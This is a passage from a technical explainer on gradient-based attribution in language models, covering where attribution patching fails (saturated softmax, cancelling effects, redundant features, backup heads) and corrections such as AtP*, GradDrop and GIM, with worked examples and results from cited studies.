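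Nanda and Kramár et al. both recommend attribution patching for narrowing down a search. A researcher ranks the components by the size of their estimates, then checks them with activation patching, starting from the top. A false positive wastes one forward pass, but a false negative is more serious because the component may be so far down the list that nobody checks it.

### A softmax over two positions

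With only two positions, the weight on the first depends on the gap between the scores, d = a₁ − a₂:

s₁ = exp(a₁) / (exp(a₁) + exp(a₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

This is the sigmoid function that turns a logit into a probability, so its slope is s₁(1 − s₁). If the gap is 8 on the clean prompt, the weight is 0.9997 and the slope is 0.00034. Suppose patching the first position's key lowers the gap by 10, to −2. The weight then falls to 0.12, a change of −0.88. The linear estimate of this change is −10 × 0.00034, or −0.003, which is about 260 times too small. If the head copies a name and the name's logit is 5·s₁, patching the key lowers the logit by 4.4, but the attribution patching estimate is a drop of only 0.02.

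The estimate can also be far too large. When the gap is 0, the weight is ½ and the slope is at its maximum of ¼. If the gap then rises by 10, the linear estimate of the increase in the weight is 2.5, while the true increase is 0.5. The estimate would bring the weight to 3, but a weight cannot exceed 1. Overestimates also occur in trained models. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the two kinds of patching on the connections between components and found that the estimates were typically about twice the true effects.

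The sigmoid also describes a head with many positions if only one key changes. The gap is then that position's score minus the logarithm of Σ exp(aₖ) over the other positions. Patching a query is more complicated because it can change all the scores.

Weights close to 0 cause the same problem as weights close to 1. For a position with a small weight α to reach a weight of ½, its score must rise by log((1 − α)/α). This is roughly log(1/α), which *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) gives as the change needed for a small weight to become large. For α = 0.001, the score must rise by 6.9, but the linear estimate of the resulting change in weight is only 0.007. Attribution patching can therefore miss a position that the head ignores on the clean prompt but copies from after patching.

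A small slope does not always lead to a miss. If patching raises the gap from 8 to 18, the weight changes by only 0.0003, so an estimate near zero is right. The estimate fails if the patch moves the score out of the flat region.

### Recomputing the softmax

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for such misses in four Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. For Pythia-12B on the Barcelona prompt, they plotted each attention component's rank by true effect against its rank by attribution patching. Many components with large effects, especially queries and keys, ranked low by attribution patching. Patching many of these missed components also changed an attention weight considerably, as expected if saturation caused the misses.

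Their repair is to compute the change in the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. For a query, the estimate becomes

Î(query) = Σₖ (sₖ after patching − sₖ on the clean prompt) · ∂L/∂sₖ

In the two-position example, the first weight changes by −0.88 and the second by +0.88. The derivatives of the logit with respect to the weights are 5 and 0, so the corrected estimate is −4.4, which matches the true effect.

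For queries, the correction requires one extra attention computation, combining the queries from the noise prompt with the keys from the clean prompt. Keys are harder because each key affects the weights at every later position. Recomputing all the weights for each patched key would take on the order of T³ operations for T positions. But changing one score leaves the other weights in the same proportions to one another, so the new weight of the patched position determines the rest. This reduces the work to the order of T². Correcting all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

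Applying the gradient after a nonlinear function instead of before it also helps with neurons. Kramár and colleagues define a neuron's activation as its value after the activation function. This choice doesn't change the results of activation patching, but it means the linear estimate doesn't have to approximate the activation function.

The correction still treats everything after the attention weights as linear. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) argues that curvature further downstream is the larger source of error. A later section examines this claim.

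Edin and colleagues later modified the softmax's derivative instead. In the backward pass, they recompute the weights at a higher temperature, dividing all the scores by a number above 1 before applying the softmax. At a gap of 8, dividing by 2 raises the factor s₁(1 − s₁) from 0.00034 to 0.018. If the gap changed by −10, the estimate would then be at most −0.18 instead of −0.003. That is easier to notice but still far from the actual change of −0.88. They developed this method mainly for positions that carry the same information. For a single saturated weight, recomputing the softmax is more accurate because it uses the actual scores from the noise prompt.

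### Effects that nearly cancel

Attribution patching can also miss a component that feeds into no saturated function. A component affects the output directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, through later layers that use what it added to the stream. If the two effects have opposite signs and similar sizes, a small error in estimating either one can reduce the estimate of their sum to almost zero.

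Suppose a neuron has a direct effect of 10 and an indirect effect of −9, so its total effect is 1. Attribution patching gets the direct effect right but estimates the indirect effect as −9.99, an error of 11%. The estimated total is therefore 0.01, a hundredth of the true effect. The same error would hardly matter for a neuron with no direct effect, because its total would be estimated as −9.99 instead of −9.

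Kramár and colleagues repair this with a method they call GradDrop. It computes the attribution patching estimate once for each of the network's L layers, each time setting the gradient that flows back through that layer to zero. This amounts to holding the layer's output fixed at its clean value, so any effect that passes through the layer disappears from the estimate. The final score combines the absolute values:

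score(n) = 1/(L − 1) · Σ over layers ℓ of |Î(n) without the effects through layer ℓ|

The sum has L terms, but the term for the component's own layer is zero, so the formula divides by L − 1. A component with only a direct effect therefore keeps its original score.

In the example, suppose the network has four layers, the neuron is in the first, and its whole indirect effect passes through the third. Dropping the first layer gives an estimate of 0. Dropping the second or fourth leaves the estimate at 0.01. Dropping the third leaves only the direct effect, 10. The score is (0 + 0.01 + 10 + 0.01)/3, or 3.34. This overstates the true effect of 1, but the neuron would rank high enough for someone to check it. In a network with 36 layers, the same neuron would score about 0.30, because the 10 is divided by 35 instead of 3. That is still 30 times the original estimate.

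To test whether cancellation explained the misses in Pythia-12B, Kramár and colleagues divided the direct effect by the total effect for the neurons that GradDrop helped most. They report ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with 10 in the example and a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. The first two ratios fit the explanation well. The neuron with a ratio of 0 had no direct effect to cancel, although two of its indirect effects may have cancelled each other.

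Effects can also be positive for some prompt pairs and negative for others, so they can cancel when averaged, as the slopes of XOR do across its corners. Kramár and colleagues therefore average the absolute values of the estimates.

### Gains and costs in trained models

Attribution patching with both repairs is called AtP*. Kramár and colleagues measured how many forward passes each method needed to find the components with the largest true effects, including the passes for checking candidates. They report the results as curves and don't give a single number for the gain. Plain attribution patching needed far fewer passes than patching components one by one. It also needed fewer than methods that patch groups of components and then search the groups with the largest effects. AtP* needed fewer still. For attention components on the Barcelona prompt, most of this last improvement came from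 recomputing the softmax.

Few misses remained. The gradient-based methods needed considerably less compute to find 90% of the important components than to find all of them. The result does not seem to depend on carefully matched prompts, since the methods worked nearly as well on two unrelated passages of text.

GradDrop takes much more compute than recomputing the softmax. For a model with L layers, it needs L backward passes, or (L + 1)/2 if the software reuses intermediate results. A backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass, so for 36 layers GradDrop takes as much compute as 37 to 72 forward passes. The number of passes does not depend on the number of components, but they must all run before the search has found anything. GradDrop also helps less when researchers average over many prompt pairs, because a near-cancellation on one pair is often absent on another. Kramár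 and colleagues recommend both GradDrop and the softmax repair for a single pair. For many pairs, they recommend only the softmax repair for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons.

GradDrop gave almost no benefit for neurons in a newer test. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) estimated the effects of all 14,336 neurons in each of three layers of Gemma-2-9B. They replaced the estimates for the highest-ranked neurons with exact measurements and compared all the results with the true effects. The table gives the total absolute error as a percentage of the total absolute effect, with the running time per layer in brackets.

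| | Indirect object | Factual recall | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching alone | 1.474 (0.29 s) | 1.828 (0.28 s) | 1.404 (0.29 s) |
| Checking the largest estimates | 1.292 (2.61 s) | 1.725 (1.29 s) | 0.909 (1.67 s) |
| Checking the largest GradDrop scores | 1.286 (3.46 s) | 1.721 (2.69 s) | 0.898 (2.62 s) |
| Checking, plus a shared correction | 0.952 (2.69 s) | 1.230 (1.30 s) | 0.723 (1.64 s) |

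The last row shows the method Zhang and colleagues propose. It measures 64 neurons spread across the whole ranking, takes the median error of their estimates and adds it to the estimate of every neuron it has not measured. This works because the errors on a single prompt tend to have the same sign.

The comparison does not settle whether GradDrop is worthwhile. It covers only neurons, so it does not test the softmax repair, which applies to queries and keys. Total error is also a poor measure of rare misses, since correcting the estimate for one neuron out of 14,336 barely changes it. The shared correction cannot single out a neuron that the gradient missed either, because it adds the same number to every unmeasured neuron. The first row is perhaps more useful to anyone who studies neurons, because it shows that even uncorrected attribution patching had a total error below 2%.

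### A bound on what is still missing

No repair guarantees that a search has found every important component. Kramár and colleagues therefore propose a check that does not use gradients. They set aside the 1,024 components with the highest scores and repeatedly patch random subsets of the remainder. Each subset includes each component with a small probability p, such as 1% or 3%. The estimated effect of component n is

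mean change over subsets with n − mean change over subsets without n

The other components are equally likely to appear in both kinds of subset, so their effects cancel on average. Every run provides information about all the components, which keeps the compute needed for the check manageable.

The differences are noisy, but a statistical test can turn them into an upper limit on the effects that the search missed. For a threshold θ, the test checks whether the data rule out an effect of at least θ for each component. If they do for every component, including the least certain one, θ is a valid limit. The procedure looks for the smallest such θ at a chosen confidence level, such as 99%. The sampling noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs. After a moderate number of runs in one Pythia-12B example, the limit fell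 to the largest effect that the search had actually missed.

The bound assumes that the effects of components roughly add up and that the measured changes are close to normally distributed. If components interact in pairs, the estimate is off by p times the sum of the component's interactions. For example, if a component has an effect of 1 and its interactions sum to −20, a p of 1% gives an average estimate of 0.8. A smaller p reduces this bias, but each component then appears in fewer subsets, so its estimate is noisier. The bound also applies only to the effect of patching one component alone, which can be zero if the component has a duplicate.

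### Which prompt to differentiate at

Kramár and colleagues take the gradient on the clean prompt and estimate the effect of replacing clean activations with noise activations, which is called noising. Nanda's original version takes the gradient on the other prompt and estimates the effect of restoring clean activations, which is called denoising. The two estimates are very different in the saturated example. At a gap of 8, the slope gives a predicted change of −0.003 for the move to −2. At a gap of −2, the slope is 0.105, so the predicted change for the move back to 8 is +1.05, which is much closer to the true change of +0.88.

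The table shows the true change in the weight from the clean gap to the noise gap, alongside three linear estimates of that change. The estimates use the slope at the clean gap, at the noise gap and halfway between them.

| Clean gap → noise gap | True change | Slope at clean | Slope at noise | Slope halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → −1 | −0.462 | −0.393 | −0.393 | −0.500 |
| 8 → −2 | −0.880 | −0.003 | −1.050 | −0.452 |
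| 0 → 10 | +0.500 | +2.500 | +0.0005 | +0.066 |
| 8 → −8 | −0.999 | −0.005 | −0.005 | −4.000 |

All three estimates are reasonable for a small change. When only one end of the change is saturated, the gradient at that end misses the effect, but the gradient at the other end reflects it. When the head switches completely from one position to the other, as in the last row, both ends are saturated and both gradients miss the effect.

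Tanyel and Ayvaz found that gradients halfway between the two prompts follow the true effects more closely than gradients at the starting prompt. In the table, the halfway slope avoids the near-zero estimates in the second and fourth rows, but its estimate in the fourth is four times the true change. Averaging the slope over the whole path between the prompts would give the exact change in every row. *SAGE* (2024) describes this averaged version of attribution patching, which is integrated gradients with the other prompt as the baseline.

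Noising and denoising can give different results even when attribution patching is exact. Suppose the metric is the product of two activations, A·B, and both are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the noise prompt. Replacing A on the clean prompt lowers the metric from 1 to 0, but restoring A on the noise prompt changes nothing, because B is still 0. Attribution patching gives the exact effect in both cases. Nanda explains that noising finds components necessary for the clean behaviour, while denoising finds components sufficient to restore it.

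In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), attribution scores reached about 1.2 under denoising but stayed within about 0.04 of zero under noising, with the same prompts and gradients averaged along a path. Saturation at one end of the path is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since the averaging should reduce its influence.

The direction of patching also affects how well the repairs work. Kramár and colleagues found that AtP* did notably worse under denoising on indirect object identification, and they had no satisfactory explanation. But on the same task in GPT-2 Small, Nanda had found that plain attribution patching under denoising matched activation patching well for queries and keys. He did warn about circuits that depend on a few attention weights very close to 0 or 1. The studies used different models and metrics, so they do not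 show which direction is more reliable in general.

Researchers who need only the noising effects can also take gradients at both prompts, with one more backward pass. A large disagreement between the two estimates is a reason to patch the component directly. Agreement is weak evidence that the estimates are accurate, because both are near zero when a head switches completely from one position to another.

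## Redundant features, when either of two would do

Two features are redundant if either one is enough to produce the output. A simple example is

f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

at the point (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0). The inputs add up to 2, but the output stops at 1, so both derivatives are zero. For the saturated unit 1 − ReLU(1 − x), setting the feature to its baseline and running the function again revealed the miss. That test fails here. Setting x₁ to 0 leaves a sum of 1 and an output of 1, and the same happens with x₂. The output falls to 0 only when both features are 0.

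Neither zero attribution is strictly a false negative, because removing either feature has no effect while the other stays in place. Gradient × input misses the pair's joint effect, but so does an exact intervention on one feature at a time. Activation patching on each feature separately would therefore confirm the gradient's estimates.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values both give each feature ½. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the output's slope with respect to each feature is 1 until the features sum to 1 at the halfway point, and 0 after that. In the Shapley calculation, whichever feature is added first raises the output by 1, and the other adds nothing.

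However, integrated gradients does not always share the credit. In max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 0.9), the inputs are nearly as redundant, since removing x₁ lowers the output only from 1 to 0.9. But x₁ is larger all along the line from the baseline, so integrated gradients gives scores of (1, 0). Shapley values average what each input adds over both orders. x₁ adds 1 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second, while x₂ adds 0.9 or 0, so the scores are 0.55 and 0.45. If x₁ dropped to 0.8, integrated gradients would switch to (0, 0.9), whereas the Shapley values would change only to 0.4 and 0.5.

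| | min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1) | max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Effect of removing each feature alone | 0, 0 | 0.1, 0 |
| Effect of adding each feature alone to the baseline | 1, 1 | 1, 0.9 |
| Integrated gradients | ½, ½ | 1, 0 |
| Shapley values | ½, ½ | 0.55, 0.45 |
| Effect of removing both | 1 | 1 |

Adding one feature to the baseline finds both features in both examples. Denoising in a language model corresponds to adding a feature in this way, and noising corresponds to removing one from the input. A component that matters under denoising but not under noising is therefore probably one of several alternatives, like an input to a logical OR. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) uses this comparison to sort a model's connections into gates. For example, a connection belongs to an AND gate if noising finds it and denoising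 does not. The paper checks this by comparing the effect of removing one connection into a component with that of removing two. For OR gates, removing one had little effect on the output. For AND gates, removing one did about as much damage as removing two. For connections whose effects add up, removing two did much more damage than removing one.

### Two patches that each suffice

Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, built redundant features for an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They started from an image of random noise and optimised the pixels in two patches so that the score for a chosen class would reach the same set value with either patch alone or with both. Removing one patch should then leave the score unchanged.

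They summed the attribution inside each patch and measured how the two sums correlated across images. A method that picks one patch and ignores the other gets a low or negative correlation. In a separate experiment, they measured how much attribution each method gave to a patch they had optimised to have no effect on the class in question.

| | Correlation between the two sufficient patches (higher is better) | Attribution to an irrelevant patch (lower is better) |
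|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.703 | 0.704 |
| Plain gradient | 0.310 | 0.835 |
| GradCAM | 0.243 | 0.135 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.212 | 0.534 |
| Extremal perturbation | −0.680 | 0.047 |

Extremal perturbation searches for the smallest region that preserves the prediction, so it need not keep both patches. Guided backpropagation has the best correlation, but Khakzar and colleagues warn that some methods may highlight both patches only because they highlight everything. The second column supports the warning. GradCAM, which uses gradients to weight the activations of a deep layer, is the only method in the table that does reasonably well on both tests.

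The correlation is also a loose measure of sharing, since it would be perfect even if one patch always received nine times as much attribution as the other. The optimisation fixes the score with and without each patch but not the slope of the score, so the gradient need not vanish on these images. The test shows that methods disagree about redundant features in a real classifier, but it is weaker evidence about how often the plain gradient misses them.

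### Redundant positions in attention

In a language model, redundancy can arise within a single attention head. Edin and colleagues give the example of a head with weights (0.5, 0.5, 0) on three positions with values (1, 1, 0). Its output is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. Removing the first position's attention score moves its weight to the second position, which has the same value, so the output is still 1. Removing only the second score also leaves the output at 1. Removing both moves all the weight to the third position, and the output falls to 0.

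They call this attention self-repair and show that the gradient vanishes in the same situation. Let gₖ again be the derivative of the model's output z with respect to the weight sₖ. Raising the score aⱼ raises its own weight at the rate sⱼ(1 − sⱼ) and lowers every other weight sₖ at the rate sₖsⱼ. By the chain rule,

∂z/∂aⱼ = gⱼ·sⱼ(1 − sⱼ) − Σ over k ≠ j of gₖ·sₖ·sⱼ

The weights add up to 1, so 1 − sⱼ is the sum of all the other weights. Substituting this sum gives the formula from the previous section:

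∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ · Σ over k ≠ j of sₖ·(gⱼ − gₖ)

Each term in the sum compares position j with another position. A term is close to zero if the other position has a tiny weight or contributes about as much as j per unit of weight. If all the heavily weighted positions contribute alike, every term is small. In the example, the derivative with respect to the first score is 0.5 × [0.5 × (1 − 1) + 0 × (1 − 0)] = 0, although the derivative with respect to the first weight is 1. The same thing happens when the values differ, as long as their differences don't affect the output being explained.

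A real softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so Edin and colleagues prove a bound instead. Suppose the contributions gₖ are equal at all positions with weights above a threshold ε. For any such position j,

|∂z/∂aⱼ| ≤ ε · sⱼ · Σ over the remaining positions k of |gⱼ − gₖ|

With weights of (0.495, 0.495, 0.01) and the same values, the derivative with respect to each of the first two scores is 0.495 × 0.01 × 1, or about 0.005.

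When two positions share the attention equally, each weight is as sensitive to its score as it can be, unlike a saturated weight. The gradient is zero because the gain at one position cancels the loss at the other, so recomputing the softmax exactly, which corrects the estimate for a saturated weight, doesn't detect a redundant key. If a patch removes one key's score in the original example, one weight falls by 0.5, the other rises by 0.5, and the estimated effect is zero, which is correct for a single key. Recomputing does help with a query, because patching a query can lower both scores at once. If all the weight moved to the third position, the estimate would be −0.5 − 0.5 = −1, which is the true effect.

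To see how common attention self-repair is, Edin and colleagues looked at heads with at least one weight among the most important 1%. They counted a case if two or more positions had weights above 0.01 and the standard deviation of their contributions was less than 10% of the mean. Every input contained such cases, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. These counts depend on the thresholds and presumably on the length of the text, which averaged 78 tokens in one dataset and 1,184 in another. In these cases, removing the two largest scores together had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone. This confirms the mechanism, but selecting only positions with similar contributions made the result likely.

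### Estimating the joint effect

Edin and colleagues compare redundant scores to computer scientist Judea Pearl's example of a firing squad with two soldiers. Stopping only one soldier doesn't save the prisoner, so testing them one at a time suggests that neither causes the death. The researchers designed their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), to estimate what would happen if several interacting components changed together. GIM alters the backward pass in three places and leaves the model's output unchanged.

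The first alteration is the higher softmax temperature from the previous section, set here to 2. It flattens the weights, so positions with different contributions count for more. In the example, the weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01 become about 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066. With these new weights, the formula gives a derivative of 0.031 for each of the first two scores, up from 0.005. The table shows how this changes the estimates when one or both of these scores fall by 3.9, which brings them level with the third.

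| | True drop in output | Estimate from ordinary gradient | Estimate at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score falls | 0.009 | 0.019 | 0.121 |
| Both scores fall | 0.323 | 0.039 | 0.242 |

The higher temperature brings the estimate much closer to the joint effect, but makes it 13 times too large for a single score. No principle fixes the temperature at 2. Edin and colleagues chose that value using one model and two datasets. They later found that the best value varies between models and datasets, and that very high temperatures make the results worse.

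GIM's second change is to freeze the scaling factor in layer normalisation during the backward pass. Layer normalisation rescales the residual stream according to its overall size. Removing one component makes the stream smaller, so the normalisation amplifies the rest.

Suppose a simplified normalisation divides a list of two numbers by its Euclidean length. Two components each add 1.5 to the first entry, and a third sets the second entry to 1. The list is then (3, 1), with length √10, and its first entry after normalisation is 0.949. Removing one of the first two components lowers this entry by 0.117, to 0.832, while removing both lowers it by 0.949, to zero. Gradient × input gives each of the two components 0.047. If the scaling factor is frozen, each gets 1.5/√10 = 0.474, which is half the effect of removing both but about four times the effect of removing one.

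The third alteration is the halving of gradients at products, which corrects for overcounting rather than redundancy.

### How well GIM works

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark tests how well a method finds circuits. It keeps the connections with the highest scores, replaces the values of the others with those from a counterfactual prompt, and measures how much of the model's preference for the correct answer remains. The main score is the average of this measure over circuit sizes. It can exceed 1, because a circuit may leave out connections that reduce the model's preference for the correct answer.

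Edin and colleagues tested 11 combinations of model and task, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 0.93 for attribution patching of connections and 1.56 for the better of two versions with integrated gradients. It beat all three methods in every combination. A second measure ranks connections by the absolute size of their scores, and lower is better. On that measure, GIM and the better version of integrated gradients tied at 0.07, and attribution patching had 0.08. GIM's advantage on the first measure may therefore come partly from getting the signs of the scores right.

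Three of these combinations also have results for exact patching of one connection at a time. On indirect object identification in GPT-2, exact patching scored 2.30 and GIM 2.24. For Qwen-2.5 0.5B, exact patching scored 1.21 and GIM 2.02 on the same task, and 0.85 and 2.47 on multiple-choice questions. So knowing each connection's individual effect exactly does not guarantee a good circuit. Redundancy would explain this, but so could other interactions between connections.

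It's less clear that the correction for attention self-repair is responsible for the improvement. Edin and colleagues removed each alteration in turn and measured how well the resulting method ranked the tokens in a prompt. The table shows their results, averaged over five models and six datasets.

| | Drop in prediction after removing the highest-ranked tokens (higher is better) | Drop after removing the lowest-ranked tokens (lower is better) |
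|---|---|---|
| Full GIM | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Without the higher temperature | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Without frozen normalisation | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Without halving at products | 0.36 | 0.60 |

The higher temperature made the least difference by far. Attention self-repair seems to be common but to have little influence on which input tokens rank highest. It might matter more for finding circuits, which this comparison did not cover.

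### The dispute over single components

Zhang and Wang tested GIM on a different problem, estimating the effect of patching one attention head. For the five heads with the largest true effects on each task, they measured the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects. GIM was less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. On indirect object identification in GPT-2, GIM's error was 55%, compared with 18% for attribution patching. In Llama-3.1-8B, the errors were 31% and 20%. The exception was a task in which GPT-2 completes a range of years, where GIM reduced the error from 44% to 41%.

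GIM also found fewer of the most important heads than attribution patching did in 17 of 18 comparisons. On factual questions with Llama-3.1-8B, attribution patching found 46% of the top five heads and GIM found 24%.

However, in their own smaller comparison on Pythia-410M with 20 prompts, GIM reduced the error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.6% and the error for neurons from 35.2% to 31.4%. If these figures describe typical components rather than the top five, both results could be correct, because GIM could improve many small estimates while inflating a few large ones. They also mention only the change to the softmax when describing how they implemented GIM. If they left out the other two changes, they tested only the part that contributed least in the token experiments.

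Zhang and Wang regard accurate effects for single components and faithful circuits as separate goals, and they do not conclude that GIM fails at its intended job. Edin and colleagues similarly argue that the right estimate depends on the causal question. If a change would affect several interacting attention scores, they favor estimating the joint effect, and otherwise the individual effect. They admit that GIM "naively" always assumes the first case, because it is hard to work out which later scores a change in an early layer will affect.

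This seems right, and the example with three positions shows why the two evaluations disagree, because the ordinary gradient was closer when one score fell and the higher temperature was closer when both did. Patching a head in an early layer can change many later scores at once, so GIM should have more of an advantage there. Edin and colleagues found that GIM clearly beat other methods in the early layers, while integrated gradients was slightly better in the middle and late ones. To learn what a single head does on its own, it is probably best to use attribution patching and check the result exactly. GIM has better evidence for choosing a set of connections that work together.

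### Backup heads

Redundant components need not be active at the same time. In GPT-2 Small, heads called name movers copy the correct name. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three main ones in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the correct name's lead over the other name changed by only 0.28 from its original 2.57, because eight backup heads made up for most of the loss. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of removing each group separately.

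A completely inactive backup can look the same as an irrelevant component in the intact model. Suppose the output is p + b + n, where p is a primary component with a value of 1, b is a backup with the value 2·ReLU(½ − p), and n is always 0. While p is 1, both b and n are 0, the output has a slope of 1 with respect to each of them, and removing either changes nothing. If p drops to 0, b rises to 1 and replaces it, but n stays at 0. Gong and colleagues prove more generally that no score based on a component's activation, gradient and removal effect in the intact model can always distinguish an inactive backup from an irrelevant component.

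Denoising can't find the backup b either, because the clean value it would restore is 0. For the primary component p, though, the gradient does better than exact removal. The backup is off at p = 1, so gradient × input gives p a score of 1, while removing p leaves the output at 1 and so gives p a score of 0.

Gong and colleagues find backups by measuring each head's effect twice:

growth for head u = size of u's effect with the primary heads removed − size of u's effect in the intact model

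In the example, b grows from 0 to 1 and n stays at 0. The same measurement works for min(1, x₁ + x₂), where removing x₂ leaves the output unchanged while x₁ is present but lowers it by 1 once x₁ has been removed.

One experiment ranked the 141 attention heads in GPT-2 Small other than the name movers and measured how well the ranking separated the eight known backup name movers from the rest.

| Score | Area under the ROC curve |
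|---|---|
| Removing one head from the intact model | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching | 0.650 |
| Attribution patching with GradDrop | 0.665 |
| Gradient-based score after removing the name movers | 0.767 |
| Growth in effect | 0.941 |

Exact removal did slightly worse than the two versions of attribution patching, so replacing gradients with exact interventions would not have solved the problem. The intact-state scores lack a measurement without the primary heads. Gradients can also work if researchers take them in both states, and a version of the growth score based on attribution patching reached 0.938.

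However, someone must already know which heads to remove. As a control, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in how much their removal changed the output. When they removed these sets instead, the growth score averaged only 0.40. Testing every possible set would be impractical, but a researcher can remove the components that a first search finds and then search again.

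### Backups or counterweights

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that many compensating components already work against the main component in the intact model, rather than switching on as backups when it is removed. Removing the main component leaves them nothing to oppose, and the loss of their opposition looks like a repair.

They tested this on four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Instead of simply removing this core, they varied its signal in steps, from its normal strength (λ = 1) through no difference between true and false (λ = 0) to the signal for the opposite answer (λ = −1). They then measured the contribution E of each later component to the verdict and fitted a straight line:

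E(λ) = own contribution + γ·λ

A component with a negative γ is a counterweight, meaning that its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens. For instance, one neuron in Gemma-2-9B lowered the margin for the correct verdict by 2.1 in the intact model and raised it by 3.9 when the core's signal was strongly reversed. The contribution of a dormant backup would instead stay flat until the signal fell below some level, and then rise.

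Of the 81 components (neurons and other directions) that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two strengths in between, with a median error of 9% of each component's range. Ahmad and colleagues picked components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion of counterweights may not hold for other components. The lines also stop fitting once the signal goes beyond full reversal.

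A counterweight that responds linearly to the core has the same slope everywhere, so a small change in the core reveals it as well as a large one does. Gradient × input would then agree with exact patching, although both would understate what the core contributes before the counterweight offsets it. A backup with a threshold has zero slope until the core is nearly gone, so a gradient taken while the core is intact misses it.

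The evidence from GPT-2 Small doesn't settle which picture is more accurate, and the model may well contain both kinds of backup. Ahmad and colleagues were able to test ten heads on indirect object identification, and seven followed the straight line, all as counterweights. But if the documented backups were all clearly active counterweights, they should have been easier to find from the intact model's scores than they were in the tests by Gong and colleagues.

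### Layers that reverse the previous layer

Compensation also occurs when no component has been removed. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what each layer of a language model adds to the residual stream with what the next layer adds. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the two additions tended to point in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Additions from layers further apart did not oppose each other on average. The opposition between adjacent layers was absent at the start of training and developed during pretraining.

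To test whether a layer responds to the previous one, researchers scaled the previous layer's output. Doubling it made the next layer oppose it more strongly, and shrinking it weakened the opposition. When they removed the output, the next layer sometimes added part of it back, especially early in the network. They caution that removal puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that this compensation may have a different cause from the ordinary corrections.

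They also used derivatives to find out which parts of a layer's output the next layer reverses. If a small change v makes the next layer add λ·v, the total change after that layer is

v + λ·v = (1 + λ)·v

For adjacent layers that opposed each other, the values of λ along the strongest directions clustered around −1 and 0.5. A value of −1 means the next layer cancels the change completely, and 0.5 means it adds half as much again. For pairs of layers that did not oppose each other, the values clustered around 0.

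If the next layer erases a feature the model has just computed, that feature's gradient could be near zero. It may not be, because the layer can use the feature before erasing it and write the result in another direction. Patrawala and colleagues average the layer's table of derivatives with its transpose, which captures how much of a change survives in its original direction but not everything the layer writes in response.

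These corrections are probably not backup heads. Patrawala and colleagues did not find the corrections in two model families, and one of those is GPT-2, where researchers have documented backup heads in most detail.

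## Searching GPT-2 for the connections behind a behaviour

Scores for individual heads and neurons show where a behaviour happens, but not how information passes between components. To find out, researchers look for a circuit, a small set of connections that reproduces the behaviour when the rest of the network no longer contributes. Gradients are especially tempting here because a language model has many more connections to test than components.

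Each component of a transformer reads from all the components in earlier layers through the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the layer's feedforward part. A head takes separate inputs for its query, key and value. A head in the last layer therefore has three connections from each of the 143 components in earlier layers and three from the token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the input text), which makes 3 × 144 = 432. The whole model has 32,491 connections, including those into the output.

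### Faithfulness as the test of a circuit

A circuit search starts from pairs of prompts. For subject–verb agreement, the clean prompt might be "The keys on the cabinet", which calls for "are", and the corrupted prompt "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, test a circuit by running the network on the clean prompt while every connection outside the circuit carries its value from the corrupted prompt. If iᵤᵥ is 1 for connections in the circuit and 0 for the others, component v receives

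input to v = Σᵤ [iᵤᵥ·zᵤ + (1 − iᵤᵥ)·z′ᵤ]

where zᵤ is the output of component u in the current run and z′ᵤ is its output on the corrupted prompt. Faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that survives:

faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

Here m is the circuit's score on the task, and b and b′ are the whole network's scores on the clean and corrupted prompts. In indirect object identification, GPT-2 small favours the correct name by 3.80 logits on clean prompts and 0.03 on corrupted ones. A circuit that favours it by 2.29 logits therefore has a faithfulness of 0.6. Hanna and colleagues wanted circuits that kept 1 to 2% of the connections and at least 85% of the behaviour.

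Patching every connection separately would take 32,491 forward passes for each pair of prompts. Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids this by applying attribution patching to connections:

EAP(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∂L/∂(input to v), with the gradient taken at the clean prompt

The loss L can be the negative of the task's score. Because v's input is a sum, patching the connection shifts that input by exactly z′ᵤ − zᵤ. The method approximates only how v and everything after it respond to the shift. As with components, scoring all the connections takes three passes through the network.

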